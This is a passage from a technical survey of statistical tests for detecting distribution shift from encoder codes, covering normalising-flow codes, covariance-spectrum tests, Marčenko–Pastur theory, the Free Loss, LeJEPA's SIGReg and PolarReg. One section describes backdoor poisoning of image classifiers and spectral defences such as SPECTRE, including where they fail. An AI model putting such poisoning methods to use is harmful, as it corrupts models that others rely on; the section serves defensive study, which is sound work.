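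The paper's analysis of missed detections considers unfamiliar images whose codes follow $N(0, a^2 I)$ for some $a$ other than 1. The stated assumption uses the length of the image where the proof needs the length of the code, and it lacks a factor of one half in the exponent. Even with both errors corrected, the analysis avoids the difficulty by assuming that unfamiliar codes are too spread out or too concentrated. In that case, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat one based on the code's length alone, so the analysis gives no reason to use the new statistics instead.

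Pooling the coordinates can also hide a large shift. If the codes of some unfamiliar images had mean $+0.1$ in half their coordinates and $-0.1$ in the other half, the pooled coordinates would have mean zero and variance 1.01. The Anderson–Darling statistic would rise by only about 0.02, and if the signs followed no regular pattern, the power spectrum would hardly change either. Yet a detector given the sign of each coordinate's mean would have an AUROC above 0.999.

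### The choice of coordinates

The distribution $N(0, I)$ is unchanged by rotation, but both statistics depend on the choice of coordinates. Adding a fixed rotation $Q$ at the end of a perfect flow changes the code from $z$ to $Qz$. The codes of familiar images still follow $N(0, I)$, and every image keeps the same likelihood, so comparing likelihoods cannot show that one flow is better than the other. But the two flows may give completely different test results for an unfamiliar image. If $z$ has length $\sqrt{D}$ and $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qz$ is a random point on the sphere of that radius and will pass the test about 95 per cent of the time, whatever the image.

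The power spectrum depends even on the order of the coordinates. Putting them in a fixed random order would scatter the correlations between neighbouring pixels across thousands of distances, where they are much harder to detect.

A single-input test that uses more than length must have this dependence. Any code can be rotated into any other code of the same length, so a statistic that is unchanged by rotation can depend only on length. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (2023) makes the related objection that reducing a code to its length may discard the evidence that an image is OOD. Wang and colleagues give the extreme example of a sequence that alternates between two numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its length is exactly $\sqrt{D}$, but its power spectrum has at most two nonzero values.

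Random projections do not solve the problem for single images. Jiang, Sun and Yu use them on batches, where each direction gives a whole sample of values. A single code gives only one value per direction, and the values from many random directions look like draws from a Gaussian with variance $\|z\|^2/D$, so they again contain information only about the code's length.

The case for using pixel coordinates therefore rests on experimental results. The flows in these experiments leave traces of edges, backgrounds and textures at the corresponding positions in the code, and the two statistics detect some of them. A better flow might leave fewer traces, and a flow for data other than images might have no natural coordinate order to use when looking for them.

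### Testing the flow as well as the image

*Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing* (Kurscheidt and Vergari, 2026) also applies a goodness-of-fit test to statistics of flow codes, but it tests the flow itself too. For a perfect flow, the p-values of held-out familiar images should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the codes of familiar images had a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, the Anderson–Darling p-values would cluster near zero, showing that the flow fits poorly.

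The calibrated scores in *The Signal in the Noise* cannot provide this check. Calibration makes them approximately uniform for familiar images however badly the flow fits, which controls false alarms but hides that the codes are not Gaussian. Bomatter and colleagues expect a worse flow to miss more OOD images. Kurscheidt and Vergari also recalibrate their statistic before testing single images and claim useful OOD scores only if the flow fits well enough.

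How closely a flow must fit the data is hard to say, because a strict test with enough data will reject any flow. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has exactly the right form, a one-dimensional Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data. Its estimated mean and standard deviation are never exactly right, so a large enough sample will reveal the error. The paper proposes testing whether the data are compatible with the model within the uncertainty of its fit, including variation between training samples and training runs.

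## Checking the covariance spectrum of codes

Zhang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images changed the correlations between the coordinates of a flow's codes, even when the codes passed a normality test. A test of the covariance alone can detect that kind of shift. The test first whitens the new codes with the reference mean and covariance, so that familiar codes have covariance $I$. It then computes the sample covariance $S$ of a batch of $n$ codes and the eigenvalues of $S$, $\lambda_1 \ge \cdots \ge \lambda_d$, which form its spectrum. The eigenvalues are the variances of the batch along $d$ perpendicular directions, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest variance in any direction. Rotating the codes leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so tests based on them do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

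### Tests of sphericity and identity

A sphericity test checks whether the covariance is $\sigma^2 I$ for some $\sigma^2$, so it does not detect changes in the overall scale of the codes. An identity test checks whether the covariance is exactly $I$.

Mauchly's test of sphericity, from 1940, uses the statistic

$$M = \frac{\det S}{(\mathrm{tr}(S)/d)^d}.$$

The statistic $M$ is the ratio of the eigenvalues' geometric mean to their arithmetic mean, raised to the power $d$. It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and is smaller otherwise. For large batches of Gaussian codes, $-n\log M$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(d-1)(d+2)/2$ degrees of freedom. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes the test as powerful against many alternatives but notoriously sensitive to non-normal data.

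The test also rejects too often in high dimensions, because sampling error pushes the smallest eigenvalues towards zero, and these have a large effect on the determinant. Ledoit and Wolf (2002), in *Some Hypothesis Tests for the Covariance Matrix When the Dimension Is Large*, simulated batches of 256 Gaussian codes. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected 18 per cent of batches in 32 dimensions and 91 per cent in 64. A standard correction to the chi-squared approximation helps up to a point. Wang and Yao (2013), in *On the sphericity test with large-dimensional observations*, found that with 64 codes the corrected test had a false-alarm rate of 5.5 per cent in 32 dimensions but 40 per cent in 56.

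John's test, from 1971, avoids the determinant:

$$U = \frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(\frac{S}{\mathrm{tr}(S)/d} - I\right)^2\right].$$

The statistic $U$ is the variance of the eigenvalues of the codes' sample covariance matrix, divided by their squared mean. When the number of codes $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ are both large and the codes are Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, $nU - d$ is approximately Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 4. Ledoit and Wolf proved that this holds even if there are more dimensions than codes. In one of their simulations, half the directions had variance 1 and half had variance 0.5. With 64 codes in 256 dimensions, the test detected the difference in 96 per cent of batches.

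John's test also detects many small correlations well. In the earlier example, 768 coordinates form 384 pairs with a correlation of 0.3 within each pair. This raises the expected value of $nU$ by about $0.09n$. With 100 codes the increase is 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, so the test would detect the correlations almost every time. A test on a single random slice would need roughly half a million codes to detect them.

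The obvious identity test, due to Nagao, uses $V = \frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}[(S-I)^2]$, the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. In high dimensions it can miss enormous changes. Suppose that a batch has twice as many codes as dimensions, and that a shift shrinks the variance in every direction to one third. The eigenvalues move away from 1, which raises $V$, but their random spread also shrinks, which lowers it. The two effects cancel, and the test would almost never detect the shift. Ledoit and Wolf correct this with

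$$W = V - \frac dn\left[\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\right]^2 + \frac dn.$$

If the covariance is $I$, the statistic $nW - d$ has the same approximate distribution as $nU - d$. $W$ detects changes of scale as well as differences in variance between directions. In the simulation with variances 1 and 0.5, using 256 codes in 128 dimensions, the test based on $W$ detected the difference in every batch, while the test based on $V$ detected it in none.

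### The spread of eigenvalues in a perfect batch

Instead of a single statistic, one can inspect the whole spectrum. Its eigenvalues will not all be close to 1, even if the codes are perfectly isotropic. Marčenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that, as $n$ and $d$ grow with a fixed ratio $c = d/n \le 1$, the eigenvalues fill the interval between

$$a_- = (1-\sqrt c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad a_+ = (1+\sqrt c)^2$$

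with density

$$\frac{\sqrt{(a_+-\lambda)(\lambda-a_-)}}{2\pi c\lambda}.$$

For 256 codes in 32 dimensions, $c = 1/8$ and the interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.83. The direction with the most variance therefore appears to have over four times as much as the direction with the least, although the true variances are equal. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that such a spectrum could lead someone to see low-dimensional structure in isotropic data. With 256 codes in 512 dimensions, at least half the eigenvalues are zero, and the others range from about 0.17 to 5.83.

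In finite batches, eigenvalues can fall slightly outside these edges. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) gives the large-sample distribution of the largest eigenvalue. For 256 codes in 32 dimensions, this distribution has a mean of about 1.77 and an upper 5 per cent point of about 1.88, which would be a reasonable alarm threshold.

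Errors in the reference covariance widen the interval further. If one whitens the batch with a covariance estimated from 2,560 reference codes, random-matrix theory gives an interval of about 0.41 to 1.92. A threshold set from held-out familiar batches, whitened in the same way, would allow for this widening.

### How strong a direction must be to stand out

Suppose that a shift raises the variance in one direction from 1 to $1+h$ and leaves the others unchanged. If $h > \sqrt c$, the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest and approaches

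$$\frac{(1+h)(h+c)}{h}.$$

If $h$ is at most $\sqrt c$, the largest eigenvalue stays at the upper edge of the interval, just as it would without the shift. With 256 codes in 32 dimensions, $\sqrt c$ is about 0.354, so the variance must exceed about 1.35 for the largest eigenvalue to rise above the edge. A variance of 1.5 gives an eigenvalue of about 1.88, right at the alarm threshold, so a test on the largest eigenvalue would detect the shift in roughly half of batches. A variance of 2 gives an eigenvalue of 2.25, which the test would rarely miss.

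The smallest correlation that moves an eigenvalue out of the interval depends on how many coordinates are correlated. If only two are, their correlation must exceed 0.354. If all 32 share the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance along their common direction is $1+31\rho$, so a correlation of 0.012 is enough.

Onatski and colleagues show that a shift weaker than $\sqrt c$ can sometimes be detected from the eigenvalues, because it still slightly disturbs the spectrum as a whole. Some authors have called $\sqrt c$ the fundamental limit of such detection, which is too pessimistic. But the gain is modest. With a variance of 1.35, just below the threshold, their large-sample formulas give a power of 5 per cent for a test on the largest eigenvalue, 12 per cent for $U$ and $W$, and 40 per cent for the best possible test based on the eigenvalues. Someone who knew the direction in advance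 could test the variance along it and would detect the shift about 96 per cent of the time.

A change in mean can also affect the spectrum if we compute $S$ without subtracting the batch mean. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.1 in each of 32 coordinates adds 0.32 to the average square along one direction. With 200 codes the threshold is 0.4, so the largest eigenvalue would be of little use for detecting this shift. The test on the batch mean detects it more than 99 per cent of the time.

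### An autoencoder trained on its singular values

Sonthalia and Nadakuditi (2025), in *Matricial Free Energy as a Gaussianizing Regularizer*, use the Marčenko–Pastur law to train encoders. They arrange the codes of a training batch of $b$ inputs as the columns of a $d \times b$ matrix, with $d < b$, and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$. If one does not subtract the batch mean, $\sigma_i^2/b$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the batch's covariance. Their Free Loss is

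$$-\frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\log|\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2| + \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2}{d} - \left(\frac bd-1\right)\log\sigma_i^2\right].$$

The first sum pushes the singular values apart, and the second keeps them from becoming too large or too small. For large matrices, these effects balance when the eigenvalues follow the Marčenko–Pastur law. The loss can also be derived, up to constants, from the probability density of the eigenvalues of a Gaussian matrix. Unlike a normalising flow, the encoder doesn't have to be invertible, and its codes can be much shorter than its inputs. In an autoencoder, training minimises the Free Loss together with the reconstruction error.

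Sonthalia and Nadakuditi check the resulting codes in three ways. First, they pool all $db$ entries of the matrix and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic against $N(0,1)$. Second, they pair each code with a different vector from a Gaussian sample to minimize the average squared distance within pairs, and report the relative difference between this optimal-transport cost and the average cost for two Gaussian samples. Third, they compare the spectrum with the Marčenko–Pastur law, or the Free Loss with its value for Gaussian matrices.

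They trained encoders with 32-dimensional codes on eight datasets, using a vision transformer for images, a transformer for film reviews and a Conformer (a transformer with added convolutions) for audio. The table gives the results on test data. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the value that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic exceeds 5 per cent of the time if the entries of one batch are independent draws from $N(0,1)$.

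| Data | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Transport error | Free Loss error | 5% point for Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet (subset) | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| GTZAN (music) | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.030 |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
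| UrbanSound | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.030 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the pooled code entries for CelebA and UrbanSound were clearly not Gaussian, and those for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews were borderline. In the plots for three of the datasets, outliers also distorted the fourth and sixth moments. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi nevertheless conclude that the method made the codes Gaussian in every case.

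The other two checks are less demanding than they look. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi also trained an autoencoder with a penalty on the squared length of its codes. The eighth moment of the entries was practically zero, so the codes had evidently shrunk almost to the origin. Yet the transport error was only 0.049, against 0.039 with the Free Loss, because 256 points are very sparse in 32 dimensions. Two Gaussian samples of that size are far apart, and a batch of zeros is about as far from either one.

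A small relative error in the Free Loss is also weak evidence, because the loss contains a large constant that depends on the units. For $d = 32$ and $b = 256$, the loss for Gaussian matrices is $-34.69$. Multiplying every variance by $u$ changes the loss by $8(u-1-\log u)$, so if every variance were 32 per cent too large, the loss would still be within 1 per cent of its Gaussian value.

Sonthalia and Nadakuditi suggest that Gaussian codes could be useful for detecting distribution shift, because the classical tests that Ebner and Henze review would then apply. They did not try this, and no one seems to have published a test of it by October 2026. The classical tests also ignore changes in mean and covariance, so they would miss a shift that changed only those. It would make more sense to compute $W$, or the Free Loss itself, for each new batch and compare it with the values for held-out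 familiar batches. It is an open question whether unfamiliar inputs would change either statistic, because training constrains only the codes of familiar inputs.

### Codes with the right spectrum that are not Gaussian

The Marčenko–Pastur law can hold for codes that are not Gaussian. The version in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) applies to any matrix of independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero, a fixed variance and a finite fourth moment. For example, if each coordinate is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the codes lie on the corners of a cube but have the same limiting spectrum as standard Gaussian codes.

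The Kolmogorov–Smirnov check would catch these codes, but other codes have both Gaussian coordinates and the right limiting spectrum. For example, one can draw the first 16 coordinates independently from $N(0,1)$ and make each of the other 16 a copy of one of them with a random sign. Every coordinate is then standard Gaussian and every pair is uncorrelated, although the first 16 coordinates determine the absolute values of the rest.

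The training curves also show that codes can have a good spectrum without being Gaussian. In their main synthetic experiment, Sonthalia and Nadakuditi trained an encoder on points in the plane. The encoder's Free Loss was within 1 per cent of the Gaussian value after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The codes were still visibly non-Gaussian after 100 epochs, and the fourth and sixth moments of their entries approached Gaussian values only much later in the 2,000-epoch run.

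Even then, the codes could not have followed a Gaussian distribution in 32 dimensions. The inputs had only two coordinates, and a continuous encoder maps the plane onto a surface that is at most two-dimensional, however much it folds. A batch of 256 codes is too small for the three checks to detect this. A larger batch would contain nearly identical inputs with nearly identical codes, whereas the closest pair among 2,560 Gaussian codes in 32 dimensions would typically be about 3.5 apart.

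Non-Gaussian codes can also cause false alarms in covariance tests. Wang and Yao show that for independent coordinates with excess kurtosis $\beta$ (the fourth moment minus 3), the mean of $nU - d$ is $1+\beta$ instead of 1. With skewed coordinates and $\beta = 1.5$, the uncorrected test rejected roughly 14 to 20 per cent of batches at the 5 per cent level, although the covariance was exactly $I$. Estimating $\beta$ from the data and correcting for it lowered most of the rates to between 6 and 8 per cent.

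That correction assumes independent coordinates, so it does not help when the lengths of the codes vary too much. For 256 codes in 32 dimensions, drawn from a $t$-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and scaled to have covariance $I$, the varying lengths raise the expected value of $nU$ by about 11. This is more than five standard deviations, so John's test would reject almost every batch. Müller and Hein found heavy-tailed lengths in a real classifier's codes, which is a good reason to set the thresholds on familiar batches instead of using the Gaussian formulas.

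### Spectra of language-model activations

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to language models not trained to have isotropic codes. As a model generates text, the method collects its internal activations over a sliding window of recent tokens and computes the spectrum of their covariance. It summarises each spectrum with 22 numbers, including the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the Marčenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network then classifies the sequence of summaries.

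The familiar inputs were general questions from the WebQuestions dataset, and the OOD inputs were legal questions from Eurlex. Across seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best type of recurrent network had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.96. With only the three most useful spectral features, the range was 0.79 to 0.83.

In these experiments, a spectrum closer to the Marčenko–Pastur law was a warning sign. Ettori and colleagues explain that familiar text produces strong structure in the activations, which weakens for unfamiliar text. For an encoder trained on the Free Loss, the warning sign would instead be a spectrum further from the law. The law can serve as a fixed reference, but whether a move toward or away from it indicates a shift depends on the spectrum of familiar codes.

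Ettori and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled examples of both general and legal questions, so its AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of most detectors in earlier sections. The AUROCs show that the spectra of the two kinds of question differ, but not that the classifier would detect a third kind of input that was absent from its training data.

### Poisoned training examples

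Covariance spectra can also reveal tampering with the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds altered examples to the training set so that the model later misclassifies inputs containing a particular trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that such attacks tend to leave a trace in the covariance spectrum of a network's learned features. On CIFAR-10, 250 corrupted examples were enough to make a model misclassify over 90 per cent of test images with the trigger.

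If the poisoned examples have similar codes, they add variance along the direction that separates them from the clean ones. For example, suppose a class has 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned examples, and the clean codes have covariance $I$ in 512 dimensions. If the two groups' means are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the separation adds about $0.045\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. By the rule for $h$, the largest eigenvalue stands out only if $\delta$ is above about 2.6.

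Real clean codes vary more in some directions than in others, so they need whitening first. SPECTRE, a defence published in 2021, whitens the codes with a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of unusual examples cannot distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which builds on SPECTRE, explains why an ordinary estimate fails. The poisoned examples contribute to the ordinary covariance, so whitening with it gives their direction the same variance as every other, and the largest eigenvalue no longer identifies that direction.

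*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE, which uses robust whitening, identified poisoned examples well on some datasets but could not separate them from clean ones on CIFAR-10.

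## Encoders trained with SIGReg to produce isotropic Gaussian codes

Training on the Free Loss controls the covariance spectrum of the codes but not the rest of their distribution. Another way to get Gaussian codes is to build a normality test into training. The goodness-of-fit autoencoders of 2018 ran such a test on the codes of each training batch. Whenever the test rejected normality, extra gradient steps on the test statistic adjusted the encoder until the codes passed, which took only a handful of steps.

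Their developers tried several classical tests on codes with eight coordinates, including the Henze–Zirkler test, Royston's test and Mardia's skewness test. At the end of training, the running average of the p-values was 0.45 with Henze–Zirkler and 0.46 with Royston's test, close to the 0.5 expected for Gaussian codes. With Mardia's skewness test it was 0.89, which suggests that those codes were less skewed than Gaussian samples. Any symmetric distribution with light tails would also give a high p-value on this test, so the result is not good evidence of normality.

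This approach does not work for large codes. In 256 dimensions the Henze–Zirkler statistic equals 1 for almost any batch, so it would give almost no gradient. Henze–Zirkler and Mardia's tests also whiten each batch, so the mean and covariance of the codes can drift during training.

### The LeJEPA loss

LeJEPA, from Balestriero and LeCun, uses a fixed-Gaussian test instead. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) The method takes several crops of each image, called views, and penalises differences between their codes. In the standard setup there are two large crops and six small ones, and the prediction term is the average squared distance of all eight codes from the mean code of the two large crops. On its own, this term has a useless solution, which is to give every image the same code. SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, rules that out by comparing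 each batch of $n$ codes with $N(0, I)$:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} n\int\left|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{it\,a_m^\top z_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt.$$

The $a_m$ are random unit vectors, redrawn at every training step. Each integral is the one-dimensional Epps–Pulley statistic for one slice, without whitening. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies using slices. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 slices and compute the integral from 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5, with $w(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$. The total loss is $\lambda$ times SIGReg plus $1-\lambda$ times the prediction term, with $\lambda = 0.05$ by default.

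With this weight, even codes drawn from $N(0, I)$ score about 1.06 on average, purely because of sampling noise. The noise is smaller for tightly packed codes, so minimising SIGReg alone favours slightly too little variance. By direct calculation, the best variance is 0.8 per cent below 1 for batches of 256 and 12 per cent below for batches of 16. Balestriero and LeCun found this bias harmless for training even with batches of 16, but it would matter to anyone who sets alarm thresholds by assuming that the codes follow $N(0, I)$.

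### Reasons for choosing Epps–Pulley

Balestriero and LeCun considered three kinds of one-dimensional test. Tests on moments, such as skewness and kurtosis, compare only finitely many moments, which many other distributions share with a Gaussian. Adding higher moments makes training unstable because the variance of the gradient for the $k$-th moment grows like $k^2$ times the moment of order $2(k-1)$. For a Gaussian slice, this product is 240 at $k = 4$ and more than eight million at $k = 8$.

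Tests on the cumulative distribution, such as Anderson–Darling, require sorting the codes, which is not smooth and is awkward to split across processors. LeJEPA also found Shapiro–Wilk unstable in practice. The characteristic function is an average of bounded waves, so it is smooth and easy to compute in parallel, and its gradient is bounded however far out a code lies.

A drawback of the bounded gradient is that it fades quickly when a projected code is more than a few standard deviations out, so SIGReg does little to bring back extreme outliers. And because the implementation uses only multiples of 0.625 for $t$, a projection of about 10.05 gives the same sine and cosine values as a projection of 0. Other slices will usually reveal the difference, but this is an odd property for a statistic someone might use to find anomalies.

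### Are isotropic Gaussian codes optimal?

Balestriero and LeCun base their claim that isotropic Gaussian codes are optimal partly on linear probes, which are linear models fitted to the codes of a trained encoder. If the codes have variances $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$ along their principal axes, the total variance of the least-squares coefficients is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$. For a fixed total code variance, this sum is smallest, and the coefficients are most stable, when the variances are equal. In two dimensions, for example, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5.

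Stable coefficients do not necessarily make predictions more accurate, however. Ordinary least squares makes identical predictions after any invertible linear change of the codes. A badly estimated coefficient for a low-variance direction has little effect on the predictions, because the codes hardly vary in that direction. If the probe penalizes large coefficients, the variances do affect its predictions. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any unequal variances there is some task on which equal ones would give less bias. But unequal variances are better for tasks that depend mainly on the high-variance directions. Das and Chaudhari also make this objection, and expect natural tasks to have this structure.

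These results concern only the covariance. The reason for choosing a Gaussian shape comes from a result about predictors that average the labels of nearby codes. If the density of codes increases in some direction, more neighbours lie on that side, which biases the average. To leading order, the squared bias of a nearest-neighbour predictor is proportional to the average squared slope of the log density. For a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the smallest average squared slope.

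This holds for small neighbourhoods, but in high dimensions even the nearest codes are usually far apart. Among 1,000 Gaussian codes in 256 dimensions, the closest pair is about 18 apart, while the density changes a lot over a distance of 1. The theorem therefore gives only weak support for the Gaussian shape at realistic sizes.

LeJEPA works well as a training method. A large vision transformer trained with it reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, and about 50 other architectures reached between 91.5 and 95 per cent on a ten-class subset. But a distribution-shift test requires the codes to be Gaussian, and high probe accuracy is not evidence that they are.

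### The number of slices

A few hundred or a thousand slices may seem few for a space of 256 dimensions. Balestriero and LeCun bound the average error in an unseen slice when the codes match the Gaussian perfectly in $M$ chosen slices. The bound shrinks like $M^{-2\alpha/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the code density. They conclude that a number of slices proportional to $d$ is enough when $\alpha$ is large, but $\alpha$ would have to be comparable with $d$. With $d = 256$ and $\alpha = 10$, halving the bound takes about 7,000 times as many slices.

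A better argument is that the slices are redrawn at every step, so the total number of directions grows throughout training. In experiments, 16 slices redrawn at every step did better than a fixed set of thousands. Increasing the number of slices from 512 to 2,048 improved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

Balestriero and LeCun also report a demonstration with 100 codes in 1,024 dimensions. Each coordinate was Gaussian, but the first two placed every point on one of two diagonals, forming an X. Gradient descent on SIGReg with 10 random slices per step removed the X, and they conclude that SIGReg detected it.

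That seems unlikely. In a random slice, the X raises the kurtosis by about 0.00001 on average, compared with a standard error of 0.5 for 100 codes. More plausibly, the descent moved every code while smoothing out sampling noise, and this blurred the X. Running the same descent on an ordinary Gaussian batch and applying the resulting movements to the X would help distinguish the two explanations.

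### Batches that pass with half their dimensions missing

Das and Chaudhari tested how far codes can depart from an isotropic Gaussian while keeping SIGReg low. They confined batches of 256 codes to a random $r$-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, then moved the codes within it by gradient descent to minimise SIGReg. A batch passed if its SIGReg was below the 95th percentile of 1,000 batches drawn from $N(0, I)$. With $r = 48$, every optimised batch passed, and each had a lower SIGReg than all 1,000 Gaussian batches. With $r = 32$, 90 per cent passed.

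To see why, suppose the codes fill the $r$ dimensions evenly and have total variance $d$, so the variance is $d/r$ in each direction they occupy. In a slice along $a$, the variance is $d/r$ times the squared length of the part of $a$ that lies in the subspace. Over random slices this averages exactly 1, the correct value, and its variance is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

Even in a truly Gaussian batch, the variance along a slice is rarely exactly 1, because the sample variance of $n$ standard Gaussian numbers has a variance of about $2/n$. For $d = 64$ and $r = 48$, the missing dimensions contribute 0.010 to the variance of the slice variance, while sampling noise at $n = 256$ contributes 0.008. The missing dimensions therefore affect each slice about as much as chance does.

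Neither quantity depends on the number of slices. More slices only make the estimate of the same average more precise. A larger batch helps because $2/n$ falls to 0.002 at $n = 1{,}024$ while the other term stays at 0.010. If half the dimensions are always missing, the first quantity falls in proportion to $1/d$, so codes with more dimensions need larger batches.

Das and Chaudhari also derive the expected value of SIGReg for a batch drawn at random from a Gaussian confined to $r$ dimensions:

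$$c_0 + c_1(n-2)\,\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

The constants depend only on the weight $w$, and for LeJEPA's weight they are $c_0 \approx 1.06$ and $c_1 \approx 0.12$. The first term is sampling noise and the second comes from the missing dimensions. Gradient descent on the codes can remove most of the noise by spacing the codes more evenly than random samples would be, but it cannot restore the missing dimensions. An optimised batch should therefore score roughly $c_1 n$ times the slice variance. The table compares this estimate with a rough calculation of the threshold.

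| $d$ | $r$ | $n$ | Estimated score after optimisation | Approximate threshold | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48 | 256 | 0.31 | 1.2 | All passed |
| 64 | 32 | 256 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 90% passed |
| 64 | 48 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.2 | Rejected |
| 256 | 64 | 256 | 0.72 | 1.1 | Passed |

The estimates agree with all four results. The experiment does not measure SIGReg's power against an ordinary shift, because Das and Chaudhari optimised these batches to pass the test, whereas incoming data are not optimised. By the same estimates, a random Gaussian batch in 32 of 64 dimensions keeps its sampling noise and scores about 2.0, well above the threshold of 1.2, so the test would reject nearly every such batch.

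The experiment is more relevant to training, where the encoder does minimise SIGReg. The comparison is still imperfect, because images are reshuffled between batches and the encoder cannot arrange each batch's codes separately. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with SIGReg on small photographs, and its effective number of dimensions, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, was 22.6 out of 64 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. They attribute the shortfall to the same weakness of the test. But a random batch of 256 Gaussian codes with 40 effective dimensions would score about 1.6, so SIGReg should detect the problem. The more likely cause is that the prediction term outweighs SIGReg.

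### SIGReg as a test of incoming batches

SIGReg could serve as a shift detector, with a threshold from familiar batches. Its formula gives a fair idea of what it would detect. With many slices and codes close to $N(0, I)$, most of the variation in SIGReg between batches comes from the batch mean:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg} \approx 1.06 + 0.48\left(\frac{n\|\bar z\|^2}{d} - 1\right).$$

In the example with 32 dimensions, 200 codes and a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate, the expected score rises from 1.06 to about 2.0, above the threshold of about 1.27. Both SIGReg and the simple test on $n\|\bar z\|^2$ would detect this shift almost every time.

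SIGReg is much less sensitive to correlations. If 768 coordinates form 384 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.3, the correlations raise SIGReg by only 0.003 for a batch of 100 codes, about a tenth of its standard deviation. John's test detects them almost every time with 100 codes, whereas SIGReg would need a few thousand. Balestriero and LeCun originally considered taking the maximum over slices, which would be less prone to diluting departures in a few directions. They chose the average because the maximum gives a gradient for only one slice at a time.

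Repeated inputs are another weak point. Das and Chaudhari calculate that the expected value of SIGReg rises by 0.8 per cent if one code in a batch of 256 is an exact copy of another.

### Why length depends on direction

Das and Chaudhari also argue that LeJEPA's two terms conflict even when SIGReg works perfectly. Suppose the codes for all views of image $i$ have the same length $\rho_i$, and let $D_i$ measure how much their directions differ. The prediction term is then proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$.

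If two images have view disagreements $D_1 = 0.1$ and $D_2 = 0.3$ and codes of length 15 and 17, the sum of disagreement times squared length is $22.5 + 86.7 = 109.2$. Swapping the lengths lowers it to $28.9 + 67.5 = 96.4$ without changing the overall distribution of lengths. The loss is therefore lowest when the images whose views disagree most have the shortest codes. These tend to be ambiguous images whose codes point between two classes, so length comes to depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in $N(0, I)$. In trained encoders, codes got shorter as their angle from the class mean increased, as expected.

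PolarReg, a proposed replacement for SIGReg, drops the independence requirement. It pushes the sorted lengths of the codes in a batch towards the quantiles of the chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. It also pushes the sorted inner products between the directions of different images' codes towards the quantiles for uniformly random directions, whose inner products have mean zero and variance $1/d$.

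Comparing directions in pairs makes missing dimensions much harder to hide. However one arranges $n$ unit vectors in $r$ dimensions, the average squared inner product between different vectors is at least

$$\frac{n/r-1}{n-1}.$$

For 256 codes in 32 dimensions, this is 0.0275. Random directions in 64 dimensions average 0.0156, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so optimisation cannot make codes confined to 32 dimensions look as if they fill all 64. The directional part of PolarReg rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted. A single duplicated code raised the directional part to about six times its usual value. In monitoring, this sensitivity would be useful for detecting a frozen camera, but a nuisance if the inputs were consecutive frames of normal video.

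On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear probes reached 78.9 per cent accuracy with SIGReg. An early version of PolarReg reached 80.0 per cent when it also penalised dependence between length and direction, and 81.0 per cent without that penalty. The final version reached 82.4 per cent. These results support dropping the independence penalty, at least for this kind of training. They do not contradict the optimality theorems, which concern the worst possible task.

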